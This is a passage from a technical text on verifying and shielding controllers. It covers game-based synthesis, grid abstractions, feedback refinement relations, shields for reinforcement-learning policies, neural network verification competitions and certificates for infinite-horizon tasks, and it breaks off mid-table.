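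The method finds such an explanation by unrolling the specification for $k$ steps and using a solver to search for inputs that lead to a violation whatever the controller outputs. The solver finds none for $k = 1$ and the pair above for $k = 2$. This explanation is *unconditional* because the environment's inputs don't depend on the controller's outputs.

Some unrealizable specifications have no unconditional explanation. In a *conditional* explanation, each input may depend on the earlier answers. Every unrealizable safety specification has a conditional explanation of some length. In a second example, the shortest unconditional explanation takes four steps and a conditional one takes two. The environment plays 7 and looks at $y$. If $y$ is negative, the next $y$ must exceed 9, so the environment plays 10, which requires $y < 10$. Otherwise, the next $y$ must be at most 9, so the environment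 plays 18, which requires $y > 18$. Which explanation is easier to understand depends on the reader, and Rodríguez and colleagues leave the choice open.

### Putting a trained network into the game

Many trained policies are networks of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ and outputs $a = \max(0, z)$, which linear arithmetic can express as

$$(z \geq 0 \wedge a = z) \,\vee\, (z < 0 \wedge a = 0).$$

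A whole network is a conjunction of such formulas. In principle, an engineer could therefore hold the policy fixed by replacing the controller's choice in the predecessor formula with the network's output, and then compute attractors on the closed loop.

Heim and Dimitrova, Schmuck and colleagues, and Neider and Markgraf solve games that contain no neural network, and Rodríguez and colleagues keep the policy outside the game. Their results therefore don't show how large a network this would work for. A rough count of cases is discouraging, because every neuron adds a case distinction, and a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has up to $2^{128}$ combinations of cases, about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

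The true number is much smaller if the network has few inputs. A single layer of 100 neurons with two inputs divides the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. But every round of the attractor computation substitutes the network into the previous round's formula, so the number of pieces can multiply. After three rounds there could be $5{,}051^3$, or about $10^{11}$, and quantifier elimination would have to remove the environment's inputs from a formula with that many cases. In the countdown, each round's formula simplified to a single inequality, but this is not guaranteed for a trained network.

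A more promising approach is to solve the game first, with the controller free to choose any move, and bring in the network afterwards. Suppose this gives a formula $W$ for the winning region of a safety game. An SMT solver can then search for a vertex in $W$ and an input for which the network's move leaves $W$. If none exists, the policy passes the local test and is safe from every vertex in $W$. The query contains only one copy of the network and needs no quantifier elimination, because the solver searches for a single counterexample.

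An acceleration lemma allows a similar test for reachability. For the countdown, the solver would look for an $x$ above 42 and a nonzero $i$ for which the policy fails to lower $x$. It finds none for a policy that adds negative inputs and subtracts positive ones, which proves that this policy reaches the goal from every $x$. A policy that always adds fails the test at $x = 43$ and $i = 1$, and it loses from there because the environment can keep playing 1. Like the earlier test with attractor stages, this test can reject a good policy.

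## Replacing a continuous state space with a finite one

Suppose the delivery robot's computer stores the robot's position and velocity on a flat floor as four 32-bit numbers. The arena is then finite, but it has $2^{128}$ states, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is far too many to list, as it was for the program with ten 64-bit variables.

Formulas can describe huge sets of states, but they become hard to handle when the robot's motion is nonlinear. Engineers often use an *abstraction* instead, a smaller arena in which each vertex stands for a set of real states. The simplest way to build one is to lay a grid over the state space.

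### From positions to cells

A robot moves along a corridor four metres long, with a charging bay in the last metre. Its position $x$ is a real number from 0 up to 4, and the robot must not hit the wall at 4. On each move it either stays still or drives forward 0.3 to 0.5 metres, depending on the floor.

Divide the corridor into four cells of one metre each. These cells are the vertices of the abstraction. An action $a$ leads from a cell $c$ to every cell where the robot might end up:

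$$c \xrightarrow{a} c' \iff \text{some } x \in c \text{ can move to some } x' \in c' \text{ under } a.$$

If the robot drives forward from the cell $[2,3)$, it ends up between 2.3 and 3.5, so the action leads to $[2,3)$ or $[3,4)$. The abstraction doesn't record where in the cell the robot was, so the environment chooses between the two. In effect, the environment picks the robot's position within the cell as well as the condition of the floor, and it can pick a new position on every move.

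In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) turn such a grid into a shield by solving the safety game on its cells. This produces a table of permitted actions, and at run time the shield looks up the robot's current cell in that table.

In the corridor, the controller wins from all four cells, and the shield forbids only driving forward in the last cell, because a robot at 3.9 would hit the wall. The shield also stops a robot at 3.2 from driving forward, although it would get no further than 3.7. The most permissive shield on a grid can therefore forbid moves that are safe in the real system.

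### Why a win carries over

Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give an exact condition for a controller built on the abstraction to work on the real system. Let $F(x,a)$ be the set of states that can follow $x$ under action $a$, and $\hat F(c,a)$ the set of cells that can follow $c$. A relation $Q$ links each state to at least one cell. On a grid, $Q$ is plain membership, as in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017), so it links a state to the cell that contains it. $Q$ is a *feedback refinement relation* if the following holds for every state $x$, every cell $c$ in $Q(x)$ and every action $a$ that the abstraction allows at $c$:

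- the real system also allows $a$ at $x$;
- $Q(x') \subseteq \hat F(c,a)$ for every $x' \in F(x,a)$.

The abstraction must therefore have an edge to every cell that the real system might enter, but it may have extra edges too.

Suppose the controller has a winning strategy on the abstraction from a cell $c_0$, and the real system starts at a state $x_0$ in that cell. The real controller takes the action that the abstract strategy prescribes for the current cell. The real system allows this action, and the next state $x_1$ lies in a cell $c_1$ that the abstraction allows as a successor. Repeating this gives a real play $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and a sequence of cells $c_0, c_1, c_2, \ldots$. The sequence of cells is a winning play of the abstraction because it follows the winning strategy.

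The real play is then winning too, provided that the engineer labels the cells cautiously. A cell must count as bad if it contains any bad state, and as a target only if all its states are targets. For a parity objective, all states in a cell should have the same priority. The proof proceeds one step at a time and doesn't depend on the number of real states, so it holds for infinitely many states, for strategies with memory and for every omega-regular objective.

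The relation can also link a state to several cells. If a sensor may be off by a centimetre, a robot near a boundary is linked to the cells on both sides. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) defines the resulting controller as allowing every action that the abstract controller allows in at least one of the linked cells. The second condition covers all linked cells, so the proof holds whichever cell the sensor reports.

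*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) explains that feedback refinement is a special case of an older notion, *alternating simulation*. Alternating simulation lets the real controller answer an abstract action with a different real one, and it requires only one matching cell for each real step. A win in the abstraction still implies a win in the real system, but Reissig and colleagues show that the real controller may then need the exact state, and may have to store the whole abstraction to keep track of the matching cell, which can mean millions of states and billions of transitions. With feedback refinement, the controller only has to look up the current cell. Conversely, they prove that if every controller for the abstraction is to work on the real system through such a lookup, the relation has to be a feedback refinement relation.

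### Why a loss may not

Losses in the abstract game don't carry over to the real system, because the environment may win the abstract game with moves that are impossible in reality. Suppose the robot in the corridor has to reach the charging bay. Each forward move gains at least 0.3 metres, so the robot can get there from any position in at most ten moves. On the grid, however, the controller's attractor to $[3,4)$ contains only that cell. When the robot drives forward from $[2,3)$, the environment can choose $[2,3)$ as the next cell, and can repeat this forever.

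A single step of this kind is possible, for example from 2.1 to 2.5, but such steps cannot repeat forever, because the environment would have to keep moving the robot back to the start of the cell.

Other loops contain transitions that cannot occur in the real system. Tools often enclose the states reachable from a cell in a box, so the box's empty corners look reachable. If the motion turns a square cell by 45 degrees, half of the surrounding box is empty. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls such transitions *spurious* and notes that self-loops are particularly harmful for liveness.

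For safety, a self-loop on a safe cell is harmless, because a robot that stays there forever is safe. Extra edges to other cells can still remove some of the controller's permitted actions, and on a coarse grid they sometimes remove all of them.

One remedy is to use smaller cells. With cells of 0.25 metres, a forward move always takes the robot one or two cells further on, so the attractor computation adds one cell per round. It shows that the robot reaches the bay within 12 moves, close to the true maximum of ten. But if the controller made decisions ten times as often, each move would be a tenth as long, and the cells would have to shrink in proportion.

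*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) looks for errors in the abstraction only where they could affect the result. A solver finds a way for the environment to win on the abstraction, checks each step against the real dynamics, and removes the steps it can prove impossible. In the corridor with one-metre cells, this removes nothing, because each step of the loop is possible on its own. The guide recommends directly certifying that the system leaves the cell in finite time, which can remove both kinds of self-loop. In the corridor, the certificate is simply that a robot that keeps driving forward leaves a one-metre cell within four moves.

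Finding such certificates is hard in general. *Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) proves that identifying exactly which self-loops can be eliminated is undecidable. Its algorithm uses a sufficient test based on gradients and keeps a loop whenever the test is inconclusive. This is cautious because the only harm an unnecessary loop can do is make the controller lose a game it should win.

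For losses in the abstraction to carry over to the real system too, the two would have to be equivalent for the purpose of synthesis. *Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance* (2022) aims for such abstractions, on which one can find a controller whenever the real system has one. No algorithm can produce an equivalent finite abstraction for every hybrid system, because such an algorithm could be used to decide undecidable reachability games.

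### Adding progress to the game

An engineer can keep a loop instead of deleting it, and add the assumption that the play eventually leaves it. *Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (Nayak, Egidio and colleagues, 2023) uses assumptions with three parts: a set $S$ of vertices, a set $C$ of controller moves and a target $T$ inside $S$. The assumption is that if the play stays in $S$ and the controller keeps choosing moves from $C$ wherever it can, the play eventually reaches $T$. In the corridor, $S$ could contain the last two cells, $C$ the forward move from the third cell, and $T$ the charging bay.

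The condition on the controller's moves is important. A robot that waits in the third cell gets nowhere, and the assumption doesn't say otherwise.

To use these assumptions, the solver first computes an ordinary attractor $A$. For each assumption, it then finds the vertices from which the controller, using moves from $C$ wherever it can, either reaches $A$ or stays in $S$ forever without reaching $T$. The assumption rules out the second outcome, so the solver adds these vertices to the winning region and starts again. In the corridor, this adds the third cell, and similar assumptions add the second and then the first.

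Nayak and colleagues extend this computation to parity games by using it in place of the controller's attractor in Zielonka's recursion. This avoids adding a Rabin pair for each assumption.

Their method first solves a game that contains only the logic of the specification, and computes a strategy template for it. Each permitted move in the template becomes a small control problem, such as "reach target 1 without touching the wall or target 2". For each problem, an optimiser searches for a *control Lyapunov function*, a function of the state whose value the controller can keep lowering until the robot is in the target. The function comes with an obstacle-free region, here an ellipse, in which the controller can do this. These regions, rather than grid cells, give the vertices of the final game, and the functions justify its progress assumptions.

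In their example, a robot moves between two rooms with a sliding door. A user can change the robot's target at any time, and the robot opens or closes the door by visiting certain targets. If the door is closed, the robot must visit the target that opens it before going to the other room. Without progress assumptions, the environment could keep the play in a false loop between two vertices, and the robot would never arrive. The final game had 826 vertices and 17,604 edges. The whole computation took 120 seconds, including 112 seconds to solve this game.

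The number of vertices depends more on the targets and the logic than on the size of the rooms, which could be a great advantage in high dimensions. The example has only two dimensions, though, and a grid would also have been feasible, since cells 0.1 units wide would divide the 10-by-10 area into 10,000 cells for each state of the logic. The optimiser also works only for affine dynamics, where the rate of change is a linear function of state and control plus a constant.

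### How the number of cells grows

A grid with 50 cells per dimension has 2,500 cells in two dimensions, 6.25 million in four and about $10^{17}$ in ten. The state of a robot arm with five joints has ten dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. Storing one byte per cell of the ten-dimensional grid would take about 100 petabytes. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 16 in four dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

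The largest grid in the 2023 experiments by Brorholt and colleagues had 7.0 million cells, slightly more than the four-dimensional grid above. It was for a voltage converter, and computing the shield took up to 79 minutes. Computing the shield for an oil pump with more dimensions took over five hours, although its grid had only 1.1 million cells. None of their examples has close to ten dimensions.

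The number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to what a method can handle. Five cells per dimension would give a ten-dimensional grid only 9.8 million cells, but that grid would usually be too coarse to show that any action is safe. A shield for a continuous system like the lunar lander mentioned earlier therefore depends on how finely its designers can divide each dimension before the grid becomes too large to compute with.

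### A bouncing ball

The running example of Brorholt and colleagues is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. Its state is its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, which only works if the ball is at least four metres up. The ball loses a random part of its speed each time it bounces on the floor. The player loses if the ball comes to rest.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields for such systems automatically. A policy trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball and lost all 10,000 test runs. When trained with the shield in place, the policy used about 35 hits in 120 seconds and lost none of 10,000 runs.

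Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the tool's designers also wrote an algorithm that merges such cells into larger rectangular regions. Merging makes the shield small enough for the simple computer inside a device.

| System | Cells | Time for the shield | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 |
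| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

Merging happens after the tool has solved the game, so it reduces memory use but not the work of computing the shield. A better choice of coordinates reduces both. If the grid uses the ball's mechanical energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells are enough, the tool needs only 5 seconds, and merging leaves 79 regions. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so a flying ball keeps the same energy coordinate and each cell leads to fewer others. On the original grid, coarser cells made the shield stricter or left no safe action.

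A grid also needs limits on the state space, but the ball's maximum speed is not obvious. The tool can send everything outside the chosen limits to one extra cell that the play never leaves. If the engineer declares this cell unsafe, the shield forbids hits that could push the ball's speed past the limit. Declaring it safe permits more hits, but is only justified if nothing unsafe can happen outside the limits.

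It also matters when the engineer adds the shield. Brorholt and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to follow another car closely. The average cost was 6,912 for a policy trained with the shield and 11,371 for one that got its shield only after training. The second policy had learned to rely on moves that the shield then blocked. Penalizing unsafe behaviour during training made unshielded policies safer, but did not guarantee safety.

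Like the earlier shields, these work with a network of any size. Verifying the network without a shield is harder because its action may differ between points in the same cell, so one has to bound its output over the whole cell. The next section explains how.

### When the transitions come from samples

The proof that wins carry over requires the abstraction to include every possible transition. Both shielding papers find the transitions by simulating each action from evenly spaced points in each cell and recording the cells where the simulations end. If a transition occurs only from states between these points, the abstraction lacks it, and the proof no longer applies.

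They chose sampling because computing the exact transitions of a hybrid system is undecidable in general, and computing safe bounds takes a lot of processing time. The 2023 paper also computed a shield for the ball with JuliaReach, a program that computes bounds enclosing all possible successors. On the same grid of 3.6 million cells, sampling with four points per dimension took 19 minutes and JuliaReach took 41 hours. With a larger time step, JuliaReach still took over 24 hours, and its bounds were so loose that even the starting state appeared unsafe. The ball is an easy case for such programs because its motion between bounces is linear.

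Brorholt and colleagues tested each sampled shield with random actions for a million episodes, because a trained policy might rarely propose an unsafe action. On a grid of 900,000 cells, the shield built with two sample points per dimension failed in at least one run, letting the ball come to rest. They found no failures with four or more points per dimension.

A million episodes without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure per episode is at most about five in a million. This bound applies to episodes of 120 seconds under the tested behaviour, whereas a proof covers infinite runs under every policy and every environment that the model allows. A year of continuous play contains about 263,000 such episodes, so the test does not rule out an average of one failure a year.

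The voltage converter results also show that a shield can pass the tests without being proved safe. On the coarsest grid, using two points per dimension produced a shield that never failed in the tests. Using three or four points revealed additional transitions, and the controller could no longer win from the starting state. The complete abstraction includes at least these transitions, so no shield on that grid could have been proved safe. The converter may still be controllable, and finer grids did produce shields with up to four points per dimension.

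Random outcomes are another way the finite model can differ from the original system. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers sampled random effects systematically or used the worst case. Uppaal Coshy's simulator draws them at random, which works for more kinds of systems but can miss rare events. More draws reduce that risk but take more time.

### Limits on speed and acceleration

Some requirements concern how the state changes. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute speed and acceleration from the last few positions on a grid. With a time step $\Delta\tau$ and positions $s_t$, the acceleration is

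$$\frac{s_t - 2s_{t-1} + s_{t-2}}{(\Delta\tau)^2}.$$

A limit on acceleration depends on three consecutive positions, and the shield can enforce it by solving an ordinary safety game in which each vertex is a short history of positions. Cano and colleagues prove that each vertex must store at least two positions, and that two are enough because the proposed action determines the possible third positions. On a road with 1,000 positions, storing two instead of three reduces the number of full-length histories from a billion to a million. If there are limits on both speed and acceleration, their algorithm handles speed first and discards every history that violates the speed limit.

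They take the grid as given and do not explain how to choose the cells. Their work makes that choice more important, because computing differences magnifies rounding errors. With cells of 10 centimetres and a time step of 0.1 seconds, every speed is a multiple of 1 metre per second and every acceleration is a multiple of 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of a falling object. A shield on this grid could not enforce a comfortable braking limit. Cells of one millimetre would reduce the smallest nonzero acceleration to 0.1 metres per second squared, but a 100-metre road would then have 100,000 positions and ten billion pairs of positions.

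## When the transition relation contains a neural network

To verify an unshielded policy on a grid, a verifier has to bound the network's output over a whole cell. The same calculation works without a grid, on a single large region.

### The local test as a question about a network

Let $W$ be a region without bad states, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ the robot's dynamics. As on a finite arena, the policy is safe from every state in $W$ if no move leaves $W$:

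$$f(x, \pi(x), w) \in W \quad \text{for every } x \in W \text{ and every disturbance } w.$$

A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and either finds an input that violates the condition or proves that none exists. An engineer puts the local test in this form by adding layers that compute the dynamics, so that the larger network maps the current state to the next.

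For example, in the corridor with a wall at 4 metres, a policy with a single ReLU neuron could make the robot drive $1 - \max(0, x-2)$ metres from position $x$. The robot moves one metre at a time until it reaches or passes the 2-metre mark, then drives exactly to the 3-metre mark and stays there. The region $W = [0,3]$ is therefore a trap for the environment.

### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

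The simplest way to check this is to propagate intervals through the network. The neuron's input $x-2$ lies between $-2$ and 1, so its output $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and so does the step $1-h$. Adding the step to $x$ gives a next position between 0 and 4, so the test fails, although the robot never gets past 3. This happens because the method bounds $x$ and $h$ separately and ignores that $h$ is large exactly when $x$ is large.

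*Linear bound propagation* keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its input. A ReLU neuron's output is never below $\alpha(x-2)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the next position satisfies

$$x + 1 - h \;\leq\; x + 1 - \alpha(x-2).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the largest possible value is still 4. With $\alpha = 1$ the right-hand side is 3 for every $x$, so the test passes. A verifier can tune such slopes for all neurons together by gradient ascent.

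In a larger network, even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose. *Branch and bound* then splits the problem into cases. If the neuron is off, $x \leq 2$ and the next position is $x+1$, which is at most 3. If it is on, the next position is exactly 3. In each case the neuron is linear, so it no longer contributes any error. With $k$ undecided neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, but a good bound often settles a case early, without splitting it further. When the network has few inputs, splitting the region $W$ instead can work better.

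A verifier can also shrink the cases by cutting away the parts it has already proved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to the verifier α,β-CROWN that does this. On one family of control problems, the addition reduced the total running time by more than half.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

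Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear condition is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, once we know which neurons are on at a violating input, we can find such an input by solving a linear program.

It is NP-hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", add the neuron $\max(0,\, b - a - c)$. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. One minus the sum of these neurons is then 1 exactly when the whole formula is true. To rule out fractions, add two neurons per variable and compute

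$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x-1),$$

which on $[0,1]$ is zero only at 0 and 1. If the second output, the sum of these terms, has to be zero, then an input with the required outputs exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A single hidden layer is enough.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses an encoding of this size to test the verifiers themselves. It contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the organisers know every answer in advance. Such tests are worthwhile because verifiers can be wrong. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one tool, 58 for another and one for the winner. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but they must currently trust the verifier when it claims that none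 exists. The organisers want to eventually require checkable proofs for those claims.

### What the 2026 competition solved

α,β-CROWN won the main track, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The networks ranged from 275 parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The winner solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters and only five varying inputs. It solved 38 of 60 problems about a set of image classifiers. However, many of those 60 were in the benchmark because earlier runs on them had been slow or had timed out.

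Most of these problems concern a small neighbourhood of one input, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph, whereas the local test has to cover a whole region of states. The cersyve benchmark comes closest to the local test. Each of its 12 networks combines a controller, the dynamics and a learned safe region, and the verifier must check that the region excludes bad states and that no move leaves it. The states have two to six dimensions, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. So the local test is practical for small controllers, provided somebody supplies a suitable region.

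Another benchmark uses a network for the dynamics as well as the controller, replacing the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor. This makes verification easier, but the proof is then about the imitation. It applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

Rounding causes a smaller gap of the same kind. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers implicitly assume exact real arithmetic, while networks run with rounded numbers. In the corridor, the robot lands exactly on the edge of $W$, where the slightest rounding error could put it outside $W$, so a useful proof needs to leave some margin for rounding.

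### Errors that feed on themselves

If no suitable region is known, a verifier can start from the initial states and compute a set that encloses all possible next states, then another that encloses the states after that, and so on. Each enclosure is a little too large, and the verifier has to compute the next one from it.

Suppose a robot starts within 1 metre of its charger, and at position $x$ relative to the charger its network outputs the move $-x/2$. The distance to the charger halves with every move. But interval arithmetic treats the position and the move as independent, so a position between $-1$ and 1 plus a move between $-0.5$ and 0.5 gives a next position between $-1.5$ and 1.5.

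| Moves | Largest true distance (m) | Interval bound (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 |

The local test succeeds here with the same crude arithmetic once $W = [-1,1]$ is split at zero. From $[0,1]$ the move is between $-0.5$ and 0, so the next position is between $-0.5$ and 1. The other half is symmetric. Both results lie inside $W$, so the robot stays within 1 metre forever. The error doesn't accumulate because the test checks every state in $W$ directly instead of starting from an earlier enclosure.

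Linear bounds would be exact in this example, but nonlinear dynamics leave some error in every step. Whether that error accumulates depends on the closed loop. If each move adds 1 centimetre to the width of the enclosure and the dynamics also stretch the existing width by 10%, the error reaches 11.6 metres after 50 moves. If the dynamics shrink the width by 10% instead, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. In practice the added error also grows with the enclosure, because a bound on a neuron is looser over a wider range of inputs.

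### Results for networks in a loop

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) applied four tools to 12 control problems. The controllers are networks with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, far smaller than many networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The table shows the running times of three tools on some of the problems and how many times the network acts in each.

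| Problem | Network decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 20 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, the robust one, was trained on whole sets of states at a time, which made it much easier to verify. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial states into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one. It used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, and JuliaReach could prove that the quadrotor completes its task only after shrinking the initial set to a hundredth of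 its width in each dimension.

Two problems remain open in their original form. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10-second task. CORA verified the controller for initial ranges reduced to 40% of their width. In the other, a spacecraft approaches another, and its speed limit depends on the distance between them. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed enclosure of the reachable states grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of initial speeds.

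The results also depend on how the engineers model the loop. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, whereas in the benchmarks it acts only at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools proved that the controller acting at fixed intervals meets the requirement.

In one collision-avoidance problem, a network advises a pilot every second to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses among several accelerations that follow the advice. The verification tools fixed a rule for these choices, such as always taking the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together, rather than exploring every combination. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe under the first rule and found a violation under the second. In a game, the pilot is part of the environment and may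 choose any of the accelerations, so the violation shows that the system is unsafe despite the proof under the first rule.

### Why no algorithm can answer every unbounded question

All these proofs cover only a fixed length of time. In principle, an engineer can extend them to any fixed number of steps by stacking copies of the network and dynamics, and with ReLU networks and linear dynamics the problem remains decidable. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues proved that without a time limit, reachability is undecidable for agents controlled by ReLU networks.

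The reason is that a ReLU network in a loop can simulate a machine with two counters, and so any computer program. As in the hybrid systems discussed earlier, store a counter value $n$ as $c = 2^{-n}$. The state also contains a number $q$ for each line of the machine's program, equal to 1 if that line is next and 0 otherwise. ReLU neurons can carry out the instructions:

- $\max(0,\, 2c-1)$ is 1 if the counter is zero and 0 if it is not.
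- $\max(0,\, c/2 + q - 1)$ is $c/2$ if line $q$ is next and 0 if it is not, so it adds 1 to the counter only when the program calls for it.

Subtraction and jumps work similarly, and one pass through a fixed network executes one instruction. Reachability is therefore undecidable for the loop, as it is for the counter machine. This holds even when the state space is bounded, because all the numbers stay between 0 and 1.

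The construction needs exact arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, $2^{-150}$ rounds to zero and the count is lost. The arena is then finite and the question decidable, but deciding it may require going through an astronomical number of states. With either kind of arithmetic, a proof for a particular controller may still be easy to find. For example, the proof for the robot that halves its distance to the charger needed only two small checks.

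### Policies with memory

So far the policy's action has depended only on the current state. A *recurrent* network also carries a list of numbers $h$, its hidden state, from one step to the next:

$$x' = f(x, \pi(x,h), w), \qquad h' = g(x,h).$$

As with finite memory, a vertex of the closed loop is a pair of state and memory, $(x,h)$, but the memory now consists of real numbers. If a robot with a four-dimensional state has a policy with 64 hidden numbers, its closed loop has 68 dimensions. A grid with only two cells per dimension would have $2^{68}$ cells, about $3 \times 10^{20}$.

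Someone who has the network can compute $h$ exactly, so the problem is size, not missing information. The local test needs a region of pairs of positions and hidden states, which is hard to choose. If the region allows every hidden state at each position, the verifier may find a violation that relies on a hidden state that never occurs there. If it is too narrow, the next move may produce a hidden state outside it.

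A policy that reads the last ten observations also makes each vertex larger. With four numbers per observation, a vertex needs 40 numbers. If the policy reads its entire history, the vertex grows with every step, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

Small memories are manageable. The collision-avoidance system above selects one of nine networks according to its previous advice, so the state includes that advice, which has nine possible values. Apart from such cases, the 2026 results give little evidence about memory, because Sasaki and colleagues considered only feedforward controllers, which carry nothing over from one step to the next.

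### Proving an endless task in finite stretches

An endless task often consists of a finite task repeated. Wang and Zhu's *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* uses this repetition to prove properties of infinite runs from reachable sets that cover only finitely many steps. Their method, VEL-∞, trains and verifies a controller for each stretch of the task, then checks that the stretches fit together.

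Suppose a robot shuttles between stations A and B. A verifier proves that from anywhere within 20 centimetres of A, the first controller brings the robot to within 15 centimetres of B in 12 moves. A second proof shows that from there, the second controller returns it to within 18 centimetres of A. Since 18 is less than 20, the robot is back in the region where the first proof applies, and it can repeat the round forever. If the second proof guaranteed only that the robot would return to within 25 centimetres of A, the argument would fail, because the next round might start from a position that the first proof doesn't cover.

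In the main example of Wang and Zhu, an agent moves through a square of nine rooms. It must first reach one room and then visit four others in a cycle forever without touching a wall. The method works as follows:

1. Translate the specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is a stretch with a *precondition* (the region where it starts), a *postcondition* (the region where it must end) and a safety condition for the states in between.
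2. For an edge, train a neural network by reinforcement learning and estimate how many steps $H$ it needs.
3. Train a simpler controller to imitate the network. At each step $t$ its action is a linear function of the state, with separate coefficients for every $t$. The training also penalises the worst violation that the verifier finds.
4. Enclose the reachable states for all $H$ steps. Every enclosure must satisfy the safety condition, and the last one must lie inside the target region.
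5. On the first arrival at a region, shrink it to the enclosure just computed. The next controller then has to work only from states that can actually occur.
6. Search for the cycle with the fewest steps and prove that its last stretch ends inside the region where the cycle began.

Step 6 extends the finite-horizon proofs to an infinite horizon. It also stops errors from accumulating, because each new round starts from a region that the proofs already cover.

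The argument parallels the nested attractors in the Büchi algorithm. The enclosures along a stretch correspond to the stages of the inner attractor, because a state in the enclosure after $t$ steps is $H-t$ steps from the target. The inclusion at the end of the cycle corresponds to the outer computation, which keeps only targets from which the play can return. Like the robot that alternates between dock and crossing, the controller has to remember which stretch it is in. It also has to remember how many steps of that stretch have passed.

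An attractor contains every state from which the controller can win, while VEL-∞ proves only that one controller succeeds from one region. If the proof fails, the task may still be possible, and another controller or a tighter enclosure may allow a proof.

Wang and Zhu tested the method on eight specifications in six simulated environments. The tasks include navigating mazes of 9 and 16 rooms, driving a car back and forth between two hilltops, and flying a quadrotor with a six-dimensional state around a triangle. VEL-∞ produced a verified controller for all eight specifications, and on seven it learned from fewer simulated steps than any of the five reinforcement learning methods compared. When the quadrotor's cycle grew from three stretches to six, the number of training steps grew linearly. This experiment did not test the effect of adding dimensions, which makes enclosures harder to compute.

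The comparison used a score that gives 1 point for the first visit to a target and 0.95 times the previous amount for each later visit. A policy that makes 100 visits and then crashes gets 99.4% of the score of one that continues forever. The score is useful for comparing how fast methods learn, but only the proof distinguishes these two policies.

The method verifies a controller that replaces the original network, not the network itself. In the nine rooms, one trained network hit a wall, but the linear controller that imitates it passed verification because the controller's training had included the safety condition. An engineer who wants to keep the network could apply the same argument to it with a tool such as CORA, but would have to work with the larger enclosures described above.

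VEL-∞ also needs known dynamics, bounded disturbances and a task that breaks down into stretches of this kind, each of which must finish within a fixed number of steps from every state in its precondition. This excludes the robot with an unbounded load, which always finishes its deliveries, but not within any fixed number of steps. Proving that it finishes requires a function that measures progress from each state.

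## Certificates that take the place of attractors and traps

A function that measures progress from each state is one kind of *certificate*. A certificate must satisfy conditions on single moves, and together these conditions prove a property of every infinite play. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states or on how the certificate was found, whether it came from an attractor computation, a trained network or a guess.

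The main objects of the finite algorithms each have a counterpart:

| On a finite arena | Certificate | Condition on each move |
|---|---|---|
| Trap without bad vertices | Inductive invariant or barrier function | the play stays in the set |
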